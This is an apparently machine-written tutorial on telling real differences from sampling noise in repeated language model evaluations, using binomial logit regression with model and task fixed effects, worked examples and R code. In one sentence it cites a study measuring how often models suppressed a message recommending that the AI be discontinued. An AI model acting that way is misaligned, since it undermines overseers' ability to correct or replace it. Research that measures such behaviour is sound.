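# Telling real effects from sampling noise in repeated language model evaluations: binomial logit models with model and task fixed effects

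## Why does the same model score differently each time it is tested?

A language model evaluation gives a model a set of problems, checks the answers, and reports the share that the model got right. People use the scores to rank models, choose between two wordings of a prompt, or decide whether a new tool helps. But a model may solve a problem one time and fail it the next, even when neither the model nor the problem has changed, so a second evaluation seldom gives exactly the same score as the first. Some of the differences between models' scores are therefore due to chance. Binomial logistic regression is a standard statistical method for telling chance differences from real ones. It estimates how much more likely one model is to succeed than another, while accounting for some problems being harder than others.

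A few words need fixed meanings. A *task* is one problem or test item that a model has to solve. A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task, and it ends in success or failure. A *condition* is a setting that the experimenter varies, such as a prompt wording or a tool. Each combination of model, task and (where there is one) condition is a *cell*, and the number of successful runs in a cell is its *success count*. Here is a small invented evaluation with two models, three tasks and ten runs per cell:

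| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Model B | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Model A leads by 17 percentage points. To judge how seriously to take that lead, we need to know why Model A solved Task 2 six times and failed it four times.

### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A higher temperature setting spreads the probability more evenly over the candidates, which makes the draw more random. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different draw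 early in a proof can lead to a different proof.

A model's scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web software, ran the same coding model at temperature 0 in two configurations that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail, and on one project the pass rate went from 30% to zero.

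The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The post also reports that repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave results identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order of the sum changes from run to run because the GPU's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

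A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With GPU routines rewritten to add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though in a separate speed test the rewritten routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

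Rounding errors this small can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed a prompt alone and in a batch of 32, over 32,640 steps. The top token changed at 62 of them, or 0.19%, and every change fell among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. An answer has many steps, so even rare changes can affect a large share of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of a small model's answers differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes.

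A model's text can vary without changing its score, so the scores need to be measured separately. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME'24 maths competition had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was about 1 point. Switching from the usual 16-bit arithmetic to the more precise 32-bit arithmetic brought both close to zero. People who run their own models can therefore remove nearly all of this variation if they can accept slower computation, but customers of commercial services generally can't choose the precision.

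At ordinary temperatures, rounding adds a little to the randomness of token sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely changes those near 0 or 1.

### From single runs to success counts

A Bernoulli trial is an event with two outcomes, success with probability p and failure with probability 1 − p. If the n runs in a cell are independent and share the same p, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution, with an average of np and a variance of np(1 − p). (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Suppose Model A's true probability of solving Task 2 is 0.6. Ten runs then give six successes on average, with a variance of 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. The count is exactly six only about a quarter of the time, and about a third of the time it is four or fewer, or eight or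 more. The variance is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where every run has the same result.

The assumption that repeated runs are independent is slightly doubtful at temperature 0. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that the rounding is the same each time for a given batch shape. Ten requests sent together at a quiet hour might therefore agree with one another more than ten spread over a week.

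The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a success rate p measured over n runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 6 successes in 10 runs, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. With the same success rate over 100 runs, it would be about 5.

A *confidence interval* is a range that estimates the model's true success rate from its test results. The method for computing a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For 6 successes in 10 runs, one common method (Wilson's) gives 31% to 83%.

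The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For example, if a model succeeds on 6 of 10 attempts at a task, the p-value for the claim that it does better or worse than a coin flip is 0.75, because ten flips of a fair coin land at least that far from five heads 75% of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence for the claim. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no real effect.

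If a model's true probability of success on a task is 0.6, two separate batches of ten runs of that same model will differ by two or more successes about half the time. Model A's lead on Task 2, six successes to four, is a difference of two.

### Run noise and task noise

Suppose someone repeats Model A's thirty runs and the counts of 9, 6 and 3 become 8, 7 and 3. This is *run noise*, the variation in scores that occurs because the same model gives different answers to the same task. If the evaluator had picked an easier problem as Task 3, Model A's score would have been higher, and no number of extra runs on the original three tasks would have revealed this. This is *task noise*, the variation in scores that occurs because the evaluator could have chosen a different sample of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these "prediction noise" and "data noise".

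Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, put both into one formula. They give each task its own success probability, drawn from a population of tasks with mean μ and variance σ². With n tasks and k runs per task, the variance of the average score is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n.

The first term is run noise and the second is task noise. Only the first contains k, so extra runs reduce run noise but don't change task noise, while extra tasks reduce both. Suppose the three example tasks come from a population in which Model A's success probability averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten runs per task, run noise contributes a standard error of 7 points and task noise contributes 17. A hundred runs per task would reduce the run noise to about 2 points, but the task noise would still be 17.

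If the claim is that Model A beats Model B on these three tasks, only run noise can mislead. A broader claim, that Model A is better at tasks of this kind, is also subject to noise from the choice of tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces that added noise, because a hard task lowers both scores and part of its effect cancels in the difference.

### How unstable real scores are

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that automatically checks each program against hidden tests. Every model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompt templates, one detailed and one minimal, for a total of 15,840 runs. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3.

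Under the detailed prompt, average pass rates ran from 31% to 87%. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on 79.7% of the problems. Models with similar accuracy could still differ in stability. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same average pass rate, 54.1% and 53.3%, but Sonnet passed 43.4% of the problems on all five runs and Flash only 36.4%. Sonnet kept that advantage under the minimal prompt. GPT-4.1-mini passed slightly more problems on all five runs than the full GPT-4.1 under the detailed prompt (50.5% against 47.5%), but slightly fewer under the minimal one. The difference under the detailed prompt was only three problems in 99, which could easily be due to chance.

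When Zhou and colleagues accounted for both run noise and task noise, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard at the 95% level, including those within the top three.

How much a score varies between runs depends heavily on how many tasks are near the limit of the model's ability. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only sometimes on the other two, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on coding work, and 16 of its 32 test scenarios gave mixed results over five runs. The size of the test also matters. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, almost 90% of the scores moved by less than a point across three runs, but on one benchmark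 of 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

A few published differences between runs are too large to be binomial noise. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B fifty times on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and found a gap of 18.6 points between the best run and the worst. With an average score near 86%, independent runs on that many problems should have a standard deviation of at most 1 point, and the best and worst of fifty should differ by roughly 4 points. Zhang and colleagues treat the larger gap as ordinary sampling variation, but something probably shifted many answers together within the same run.

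Even modest noise can change how models rank. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 105 maths problems, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ranking from a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined, although the combined order can be wrong too. Large gaps between models led to the same conclusion after one run as after three. At the top of the table, Grok-4 answered 79.7% correctly and o3-mini 77.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.43).

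Most of the differences people argue over look more like that last one, such as a new model scoring two points above the old one or a reworded prompt gaining three. In the small example, Model A has five more successes than Model B out of thirty. What would show that a lead like this is more than chance?

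## How does a binomial logit with model and task fixed effects work?

The simplest way to test Model A's lead of 18 successes to 13 is to pile up each model's thirty runs and compare the two piles. But the runs came from three tasks of very different difficulty, and the piles hide which run belonged to which task. A sharper test compares the models on one task at a time, where both face the same difficulty, and then combines the three comparisons into one estimate. A binomial logistic regression with fixed effects does this in a single calculation. A *fixed effect* is a separate number that the regression estimates for each model or task, without any assumption about how those numbers spread out. (Statisticians call the regression itself a "model" too, but "regression" avoids the confusion.)

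### Odds and log-odds

The *odds* of success are the probability of success, p, divided by the probability of failure, 1 − p. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or four successes for each failure. The *log-odds*, or *logit*, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit. An *odds ratio* is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another.

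A second invented evaluation uses numbers that make the arithmetic exact. It again has ten runs per cell, but the tasks are now listed from hardest to easiest and Model B scores higher.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Model B | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Odds for Model A | 1/9 | 4/6 | 8/2 | 13/17 |
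| Odds for Model B | 2/8 | 6/4 | 9/1 | 17/13 |
| Odds ratio, B to A | 9/4 | 9/4 | 9/4 | 1.71 |

In percentage points, Model B leads by 10 on Task 1, 20 on Task 2 and 10 on Task 3. In odds, it leads by the same factor on every task, 9/4. One number therefore describes Model B's advantage on all three tasks. (The 1.71 in the last column is smaller, for a reason that comes up with the pooled test below.)

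### The equation

The regression assumes that the true probabilities follow this pattern:

logit(p) = intercept + model effect + task effect

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a constant odds ratio becomes a constant difference in log-odds. Rodríguez gives another reason to use this scale in *Logit Models for Binary Data*, lecture notes from Princeton University. A sum of effects can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Every log-odds value corresponds to a probability in that range.

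The equation needs a starting point, because adding 1 to every model effect and subtracting 1 from the intercept would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The usual solution is to choose one model and one task as *reference levels* and set their effects to zero. With Model A and Task 1 as references, the numbers are:

- The intercept is the log-odds of Model A on Task 1, log(1/9) = −2.197.
- The effect of Model B is log(9/4) = 0.811.
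- The effect of Task 2 is log(6) = 1.792, because Model A's odds there are six times its odds on Task 1.
- The effect of Task 3 is log(36) = 3.584, because Model A's odds there are 36 times its odds on Task 1.

Model B's log-odds on Task 3 are the sum of the intercept, the effect of Model B and the effect of Task 3. That sum is about 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 and a probability of 0.9.

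Choosing a different reference changes the reported numbers but not the comparisons. With Model B as the reference, the effect of Model A would be −0.811. Readers need to know the reference to interpret a published table. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), which tested models on facts about threatened species, used Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference model and questions about a species' Red List category as the reference kind of question. Its odds ratio of 2.31 for questions about geographic distribution compares two kinds of question for the same model, and means that the odds of a correct answer were 2.31 times as high on distribution questions as on category questions.

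If the experimenter also varies a condition, the equation gains a third term:

logit(p) = intercept + model effect + task effect + condition effect

Suppose both models attempt all three tasks under a short prompt and a long one. That makes twelve cells instead of six, but adds only one number to estimate, the log of the odds ratio between the prompts for the same model on the same task. The equation assumes that the long prompt helps both models equally, unless it includes an *interaction* term, which gives each model its own prompt effect.

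### Fitting the equation to the counts

In a cell with n runs and success probability p, the binomial probability of exactly y successes is proportional to p^y (1 − p)^(n − y). Multiplying these probabilities over all the cells gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole table of counts for a given set of effects. The regression chooses the effects that make the likelihood as large as possible. Software works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over cells:

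log-likelihood = Σ [y log(p) + (n − y) log(1 − p)] + a constant

As Rodríguez notes, you can enter the data as counts or as single runs. Six counts give the same estimates and standard errors as sixty rows of zeros and ones.

The best-fitting effects have a simple property. If a cell's log-odds rise slightly, its log-likelihood changes at a rate of y − np, the observed count minus the expected one. Model B's effect raises or lowers the log-odds in all of Model B's cells together. At the maximum, a small change in that effect no longer improves the fit, so the differences y − np must add up to zero over Model B's cells. The same holds for every task. This gives the fitting equations:

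- For each model, the expected successes over all tasks equal the observed successes.
- For each task, the expected successes over all models equal the observed successes.

The example has five such totals, 13 and 17 for the models and 3, 10 and 17 for the tasks. Both sets add up to 30, so one of the five equations is redundant, leaving four equations for four unknowns. Here the regression reproduces every cell exactly, so all the totals match.

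Real counts seldom fit that well. In the first evaluation, the odds ratios in Model A's favour are 2.25, 2.25 and 3.86. No single odds ratio matches all three, and the regression settles on 2.61. The table gives the observed counts, with the fitted ones in brackets:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 (9.08) | 6 (6.18) | 3 (2.74) | 18 (18) |
| Model B | 8 (7.92) | 4 (3.82) | 1 (1.26) | 13 (13) |
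| Total | 17 (17) | 10 (10) | 4 (4) | 31 (31) |

The single cells are off by up to a quarter of a success, but the totals all agree.

In general no formula gives these numbers directly, so software finds them by repeated approximation. Rodríguez's *Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* describes the steps. The software first computes rough log-odds for each cell, adding half a success and half a failure so that a count of zero doesn't produce an infinite value. It then fits a weighted linear regression to these log-odds, giving more weight to cells with more information. It uses the result to compute new weights and slightly corrected log-odds, and repeats the regression until the estimates stop changing.

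The fitting equations also imply that when every model has the same number of runs on every task, the model with more successes always gets the larger effect, so the regression ranks models in the same order as a plain leaderboard. It does change the estimate of how much of a lead could be due to chance.

### Why it helps to compare within tasks

The equations for Model A and Model B on the same task contain the same intercept and task effect. Subtracting Model A's equation from Model B's cancels these terms and leaves only the difference between the two model effects, so the task's difficulty can't favour either model.

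This matters most when the models had different numbers of runs per task. Suppose Model A made 40 runs on the easy Task 3 instead of 10, and Model B made 40 runs on the hard Task 1, with all the success rates unchanged:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 32 of 40 | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| Model B | 8 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 23 of 60 (38%) |

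Model B still has the higher success rate on every task, but Model A's overall success rate is now 23 percentage points higher. In a test on the totals, Model A's lead would be significant (p = 0.01). The regression still estimates an odds ratio of 9/4 in favour of Model B, because it never compares a run on Task 1 with a run on Task 3.

Real evaluations have gaps of this sort. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, describes the results of 72 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time. Only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have a result, because newer models attempted all 1,055 problems, while older ones attempted the 713 or 880 that existed at the time. If the later problems are harder, plain averages make the older models look better than they should relative to the newer ones.

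If the data include only two models, a task that one of them never attempted adds nothing to the comparison. A third model that attempted every task can provide indirect evidence by linking the older problems to the newer ones, but that link depends on the equation being right. If the older models would have done unusually badly on the newer problems, the data can't show it, because those models never attempted them.

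### Is the lead more than chance?

The standard error of the log odds ratio comes from the variance of each cell's success count, W = np(1 − p). One extra success moves the cell's log-odds by about 1/W, so the variance of the log-odds is about W × (1/W)² = 1/W. For a given n, W is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are estimated most precisely in cells near 50%.

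Within one task, the difference between the two models' log-odds has variance 1/W_A + 1/W_B. The reciprocal of that variance is W_A W_B/(W_A + W_B), which measures how much information the task provides.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W for Model A | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| W for Model B | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| W_A W_B/(W_A + W_B) | 0.576 | 1.200 | 0.576 |

Information from separate tasks is additive. The total here is 2.352, and Task 2 supplies half of it. The variance of the estimate is 1/2.352 = 0.425, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.652.

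The *Wald test* divides the estimate by its standard error, which gives z = 0.811/0.652 = 1.24. If the two models were equally good, z would approximately follow the standard normal distribution, so p is about 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the log odds ratio is 0.811 ± 1.96 × 0.652, or −0.467 to 2.089. Exponentiating both ends gives an odds ratio between 0.63 and 8.1, so the counts are compatible with Model B being anywhere from somewhat worse than Model A to far better.

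For Model A's lead in the first evaluation, the same calculation gives a log odds ratio of 0.960 with a standard error of 0.640, so z is 1.50 and p is 0.13. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.75 to 9.2. A lead of 18 to 13 over these three tasks is weak evidence that Model A is better.

### What pooling the runs would lose

A pooled test of 13 out of 30 against 17 out of 30 gives z of about 1.04 and p of about 0.30, compared with 1.24 and 0.21 from the regression on the same counts. The pooled test overestimates the run noise because it includes the difference between easy and hard tasks. It uses the same success probability, 13/30, for all thirty of Model A's runs, which implies a variance of 7.4 for the total number of successes. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on the three tasks, the variance is only 0.9 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.9.

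On the log-odds scale, the loss from pooling comes from a smaller estimate. Pooling reduces the standard error from 0.652 to 0.521, but it reduces the estimate proportionally more, from 0.811 to 0.537, which is the log of the odds ratio of 1.71 in the first table. Mixing easy and hard tasks brings the odds ratio closer to 1, even when both models made the same number of runs on every task. The ratio of 1.71 compares the models' odds of success on a task drawn at random from the three, so it isn't a less accurate estimate of 9/4, which is the odds ratio on any particular task.

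### The likelihood-ratio test

The Wald test uses one fit of the regression, whereas the *likelihood-ratio test* compares two, with and without the effect in question, to see how much worse the fit is without it. The *deviance* measures misfit as twice the gap between the log-likelihood of a perfect fit and that of the regression.

Without a model effect, the regression fits the same success rates for both models, 15%, 50% and 85% on the three tasks, and its deviance is 1.60. With the model effect, the fit is perfect and the deviance is 0. If the models were equally good, the drop in deviance would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the simpler regression leaves out one number. For a drop of 1.60, this likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.21, the same as the Wald test to two digits. For the first evaluation, the p-values differ slightly, at 0.12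 for the likelihood-ratio test and 0.13 for the Wald test. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the two tests agree in large samples and the likelihood-ratio test is better in small samples.

The likelihood-ratio test can also examine several effects at once. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) compared four methods of using five language models, with 200 items from each of three sources: Codeforces (programming), Lichess (chess) and AMC (competition maths). Its regressions treat items as random effects, but the test works in the same way. On Lichess, adding an average effect for each method improved the fit by 4.3 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.23). Letting the method effects differ between models improved it by a further 30.7 on twelve (p = 0.002). The effect of the method on chess therefore depended on the model, which a reader could not tell from the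 first test alone. On Codeforces and AMC, both tests gave clear results. Letting the method effects vary with an item's difficulty did not improve the fit on any of the three sources.

### Running it in R

In the statistics language R, the whole regression takes one line. The data need one row per cell, with columns for the model, the task, the successes and the failures:

`fit <- glm(cbind(successes, failures) ~ model + task, family = binomial, data = d)`

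The command `summary(fit)` prints each effect with its standard error and Wald test, and `drop1(fit, test = "Chisq")` runs a likelihood-ratio test for each term. Adding `+ condition` to the formula includes the effect of a prompt or tool. R takes the first level in alphabetical order as the reference unless the user chooses another.

Analysts often number the tasks and forget that R treats numbers as quantities. If the task column contains 1, 2 and 3, R fits a straight line through the tasks, which forces Task 3 to differ from Task 2 by as much as Task 2 differs from Task 1. Writing `factor(task)` in the formula gives each task its own effect.

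### From school tests to a general method

The equation is much older than language models. Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, developed it for intelligence tests. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), Rasch gave the probability that a person answers an item correctly as

θσ/(1 + θσ)

where θ describes the person and σ describes how easy the item is. The odds of a correct answer are then simply θσ, and the log-odds are log θ + log σ, a person effect plus an item effect. Put a language model in place of the person and a task in place of the item, and this is the regression above.

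Rasch proved that the totals contain all the information about the effects. An analyst can estimate the items' effects from the item totals without knowing the people's abilities, and vice versa. Rasch also stressed that this requires no assumption about how ability varies in a population, whereas earlier test theory had usually made one.

Evaluators can check whether model and task effects are additive by running each language model on each task many times, which Rasch could not do with schoolchildren. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out that a person who meets the same question twice remembers it, so a tester sees only one right or wrong answer per person and item. A language model can start fresh on every attempt, so evaluators can measure its success probability on each task. The effects are not additive if, for example, one model beats another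 at maths but trails it at coding.

For the first evaluation, the deviance of the fitted regression is 0.14 on two degrees of freedom. This gives no sign of a departure from additivity, although ten runs per cell are too few to detect any but a large one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* judges that Rasch's equation and a close relative of it fit AI benchmark data well. But the chess result above shows that the effect of a method or prompt may not be additive, so it is worth testing for an interaction before reporting a single average.

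Rasch's setting also revealed a drawback of fixed effects. Each new task adds another effect to estimate, so adding tasks never improves the estimate of any single task's effect. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module on test theory, explains for the equivalent case of people and items how errors in the many task effects bias the few model effects. The bias exaggerates differences between models. With two models and one run per cell, the estimated log odds ratio approaches twice its true value as the number of tasks grows. For small effects, the exaggeration is a factor of about N/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs per task across all models. With two models, three runs each per task give a factor of 6/5, or 20% too much, and ten runs each give 20/19, or about 5%. Analysts with very few runs can avoid the problem with *conditional* logistic regression, which follows Rasch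 in taking each task's total number of successes as given and so never estimates the task effects.

Rasch's work concerned tests, but other statisticians had used the same additive equation for tables of proportions in general since 1952, when Dyke and Patterson introduced it as "fitting constants on a logit scale". Each kind of data still had its own technique, however. In *GLMs and GLIM* (2014), an Institute of Mathematical Statistics column, a statistician remembers learning either to transform counts and proportions and apply an ordinary linear regression, or to use one of the special methods for binary data.

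Nelder and Wedderburn (1972), in *Generalized linear models*, brought these techniques together. Their framework combines a probability distribution for the data, a sum of effects, and a link between the two. A binomial distribution with a logit link gives the regression described here, and a normal distribution with no transformation gives ordinary linear regression. Nelder and Wedderburn showed that one algorithm, the repeated weighted regression that R still uses, fits every member of the family. They also introduced the deviance, which analysts can use to test effects in all these regressions, much as they use the analysis of variance for normally distributed data.

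### Kuhn's case for standard methods

Max Kuhn, a statistician at the software company Posit, argues that people who evaluate language models have been reinventing tools from that era. In *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* (2025), Kuhn and his colleague Simon Couch say that generalized linear models "solve nearly all the variations of this problem". They treat an evaluation as an ordinary designed experiment that compares a few groups using repeated measurements on the same questions. The same approach works for different types of score if the distribution is changed to match. For example, pass or fail scores call for logistic regression, and scores between 0% and 100% call for beta regression.

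Kuhn and Couch criticize *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic that derives separate standard-error formulas for different evaluation designs. They find it statistically correct but short-sighted, since a regression produces the right standard errors for each design without new formulas. The regression also estimates the difficulty of every question, which helps developers see where a prompt is failing.

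In the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, Kuhn (2025) compared ignoring the questions to running an ordinary t-test on paired data, and said that doing so inflates the standard errors and leaves the experiment underpowered. The pooled test above does lose power, but in a logistic regression this happens because the estimate shrinks more than its standard error does.

In Kuhn and Couch's example, three models each answered 25 questions about R three times. A grader marked each answer incorrect, partially correct or correct, so they used an extension of logistic regression for ordered grades, with questions as a random effect. Kuhn recommends using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the models differ at all before comparing pairs. In this example, that test gave p = 0.27. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of a better grade were 1.73 times those of GPT-4.1 (p = 0.156), and Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds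 were about the same as GPT-4.1's.

The slides give a 95% interval of 0.92 to 3.26 for that odds ratio, but the p-value beside it is consistent only with a 90% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 3.7.

Kuhn prefers a Bayesian version of the analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the effects. It gave a 92.3% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet was better than GPT-4.1, and Kuhn remarked that this sounds much more emphatic than the p-value of 0.156. The probability adds almost no new information, because with a vague prior, the probability that the apparent leader is worse is about half the p-value. Half of 0.156 is 7.8%, which leaves a 92.2% probability that the leader is better.

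Kuhn's main point is right. For success counts from a planned set of models and tasks, the standard regression does what the special formulas do and adapts more easily. But it assumes that the runs were independent and the effects are additive, and an analyst who runs one line of R may never check either assumption. The output is also easy to misread. In the talk, Kuhn described the odds ratio of 1.73 as "about a 73% improvement", but the 73% refers to the odds. If GPT-4.1 answers a pass-or-fail question correctly 50% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.73 would raise the success rate to 63%.

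## How is a log-odds estimate turned into percentage points?

A team choosing between two models usually wants to know how many more tasks in a hundred the better one will solve. An odds ratio can't answer that without knowing how hard the tasks are. In the worked example, an odds ratio of 9/4 gave Model B leads of 10, 20 and 10 percentage points on the three tasks. On very easy or very hard tasks, the same odds ratio would hardly show:

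| Model A's success rate | 1% | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B's success rate | 2.2% | 10.6% | 60% | 90% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Gap in points | 1.2 | 5.6 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

At this odds ratio, the gap on any task is at most 20 percentage points. For an odds ratio θ above 1, the largest possible gap is (√θ − 1)/(√θ + 1), which occurs when the two success rates are equally far above and below 50%.

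Some evaluators prefer odds ratios for this reason. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how often 23 language models took actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They point out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a far bigger relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. This is a good argument for using odds ratios to find out what causes a rare behaviour. But a company that runs the model a thousand times can expect forty extra incidents in either case.

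Järviniemi and colleagues also say that an odds ratio of 2 loosely means a doubled rate, which is true only for rare events. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 50% to 67%. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, say this approximation works only for starting rates up to about 10%.

### The average predicted difference

To get one number in points, the analyst uses the fitted regression to predict every task twice, once for each model. With Model A, the predictions for the three tasks are 10%, 40% and 80%, which average 43.3%. With Model B they are 20%, 60% and 90%, which average 56.7%. The *average predicted difference* is 13.3 points. As a formula, with N tasks, it is

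(1/N) Σ [predicted rate of Model B on task i − predicted rate of Model A on task i].

Economists call this an average marginal effect or average partial effect, and *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (2022) lists other names, including "predicted change in probability". Language model researchers use it too. For example, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports its regression results this way because log-odds are hard to read.

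Computing the gap only once, for a task of average difficulty, can misstate the average gap. Averaging the log-odds of the three tasks gives success rates of exactly 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points, which is 1.5 times the real average. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019) note in *Marginal Effects* that plugging in averages can also describe an impossible case, such as a patient who is "50% pregnant".

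When both models have the same number of runs on every task, the average predicted difference equals the gap between their overall success rates, here 17/30 − 13/30, because the fitting equations make each model's expected total match its observed total. With unequal runs, the two numbers can differ widely. In the earlier example of this, Model A was ahead by 23 points in the raw totals, but Model B is still ahead by 13.3 points in the average predicted difference.

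Even then, the analyst has to decide whether to average over runs or tasks. If the data have one row per run instead of one per cell, most software gives more weight to tasks with more runs, and the lead in that example becomes 11.7 points. Counting each task once is usually easier to defend, since the number of runs doesn't measure a task's importance.

### The delta method

The 13.3 points depend on four estimates (the intercept, the effect of Model B and two task effects), each with its own error. The *delta method* calculates the resulting error in the 13.3 points. It replaces a curve with its tangent line, as *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R and Python code* (2020) explains.

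If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the standard error of its log-odds is 1/√2.4, or 0.645. Near a success rate of 60%, the probability rises by about p(1 − p) = 0.24 per unit of log-odds. The standard error of the probability is therefore about 0.24 × 0.645 = 0.155, or about 15 percentage points. The direct formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the same result.

For the average gap, the software finds one slope for each of the four estimates. A small rise in Model B's effect increases the average gap by 0.163 times as much, because 0.163 is the mean of p(1 − p) over Model B's three cells. On its own, that slope would turn the standard error of 0.652 into 10.7 points. The errors in the other three estimates also matter, and they are correlated with the error in Model B's effect. The delta method combines them all:

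variance of the gap = Σ Σ (slope i) × (slope j) × (covariance of estimates i and j).

The result is a standard error of 10.4 points and a 95% interval from −7 to +34. With equal numbers of runs, the same standard error can be calculated more simply. Each model's success count has a variance of 4.9, so the standard error is √(4.9 + 4.9)/30. In R, the command `avg_comparisons(fit, variables = "model")` from the marginaleffects package gives both the gap and its standard error. The interval accounts only for run noise on these three tasks.

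Kuhn's complaint about ignoring the questions is exactly right on the percentage-point scale. A pooled analysis leaves the estimate at 13.3 points but raises its standard error from 10.4 to 12.8 points.

The delta method approximates the curve that converts log-odds to probability with a tangent line, which is inaccurate near 0% or 100%. For 9 successes in 10 runs, it gives an interval of 71% to 109%, and a success rate above 100% is impossible. Computing the interval in log-odds and then converting its ends to probabilities gives 53% to 99%.

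### Why pooling changes the odds ratio

The average of the three gaps, 10, 20 and 10 points, equals the gap between the two models' averages. Odds ratios don't average this way. Pooling the tasks lowered the odds ratio from 2.25 to 1.71, even though there was no *confounding*, meaning that neither model had an easier set of tasks. Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*.

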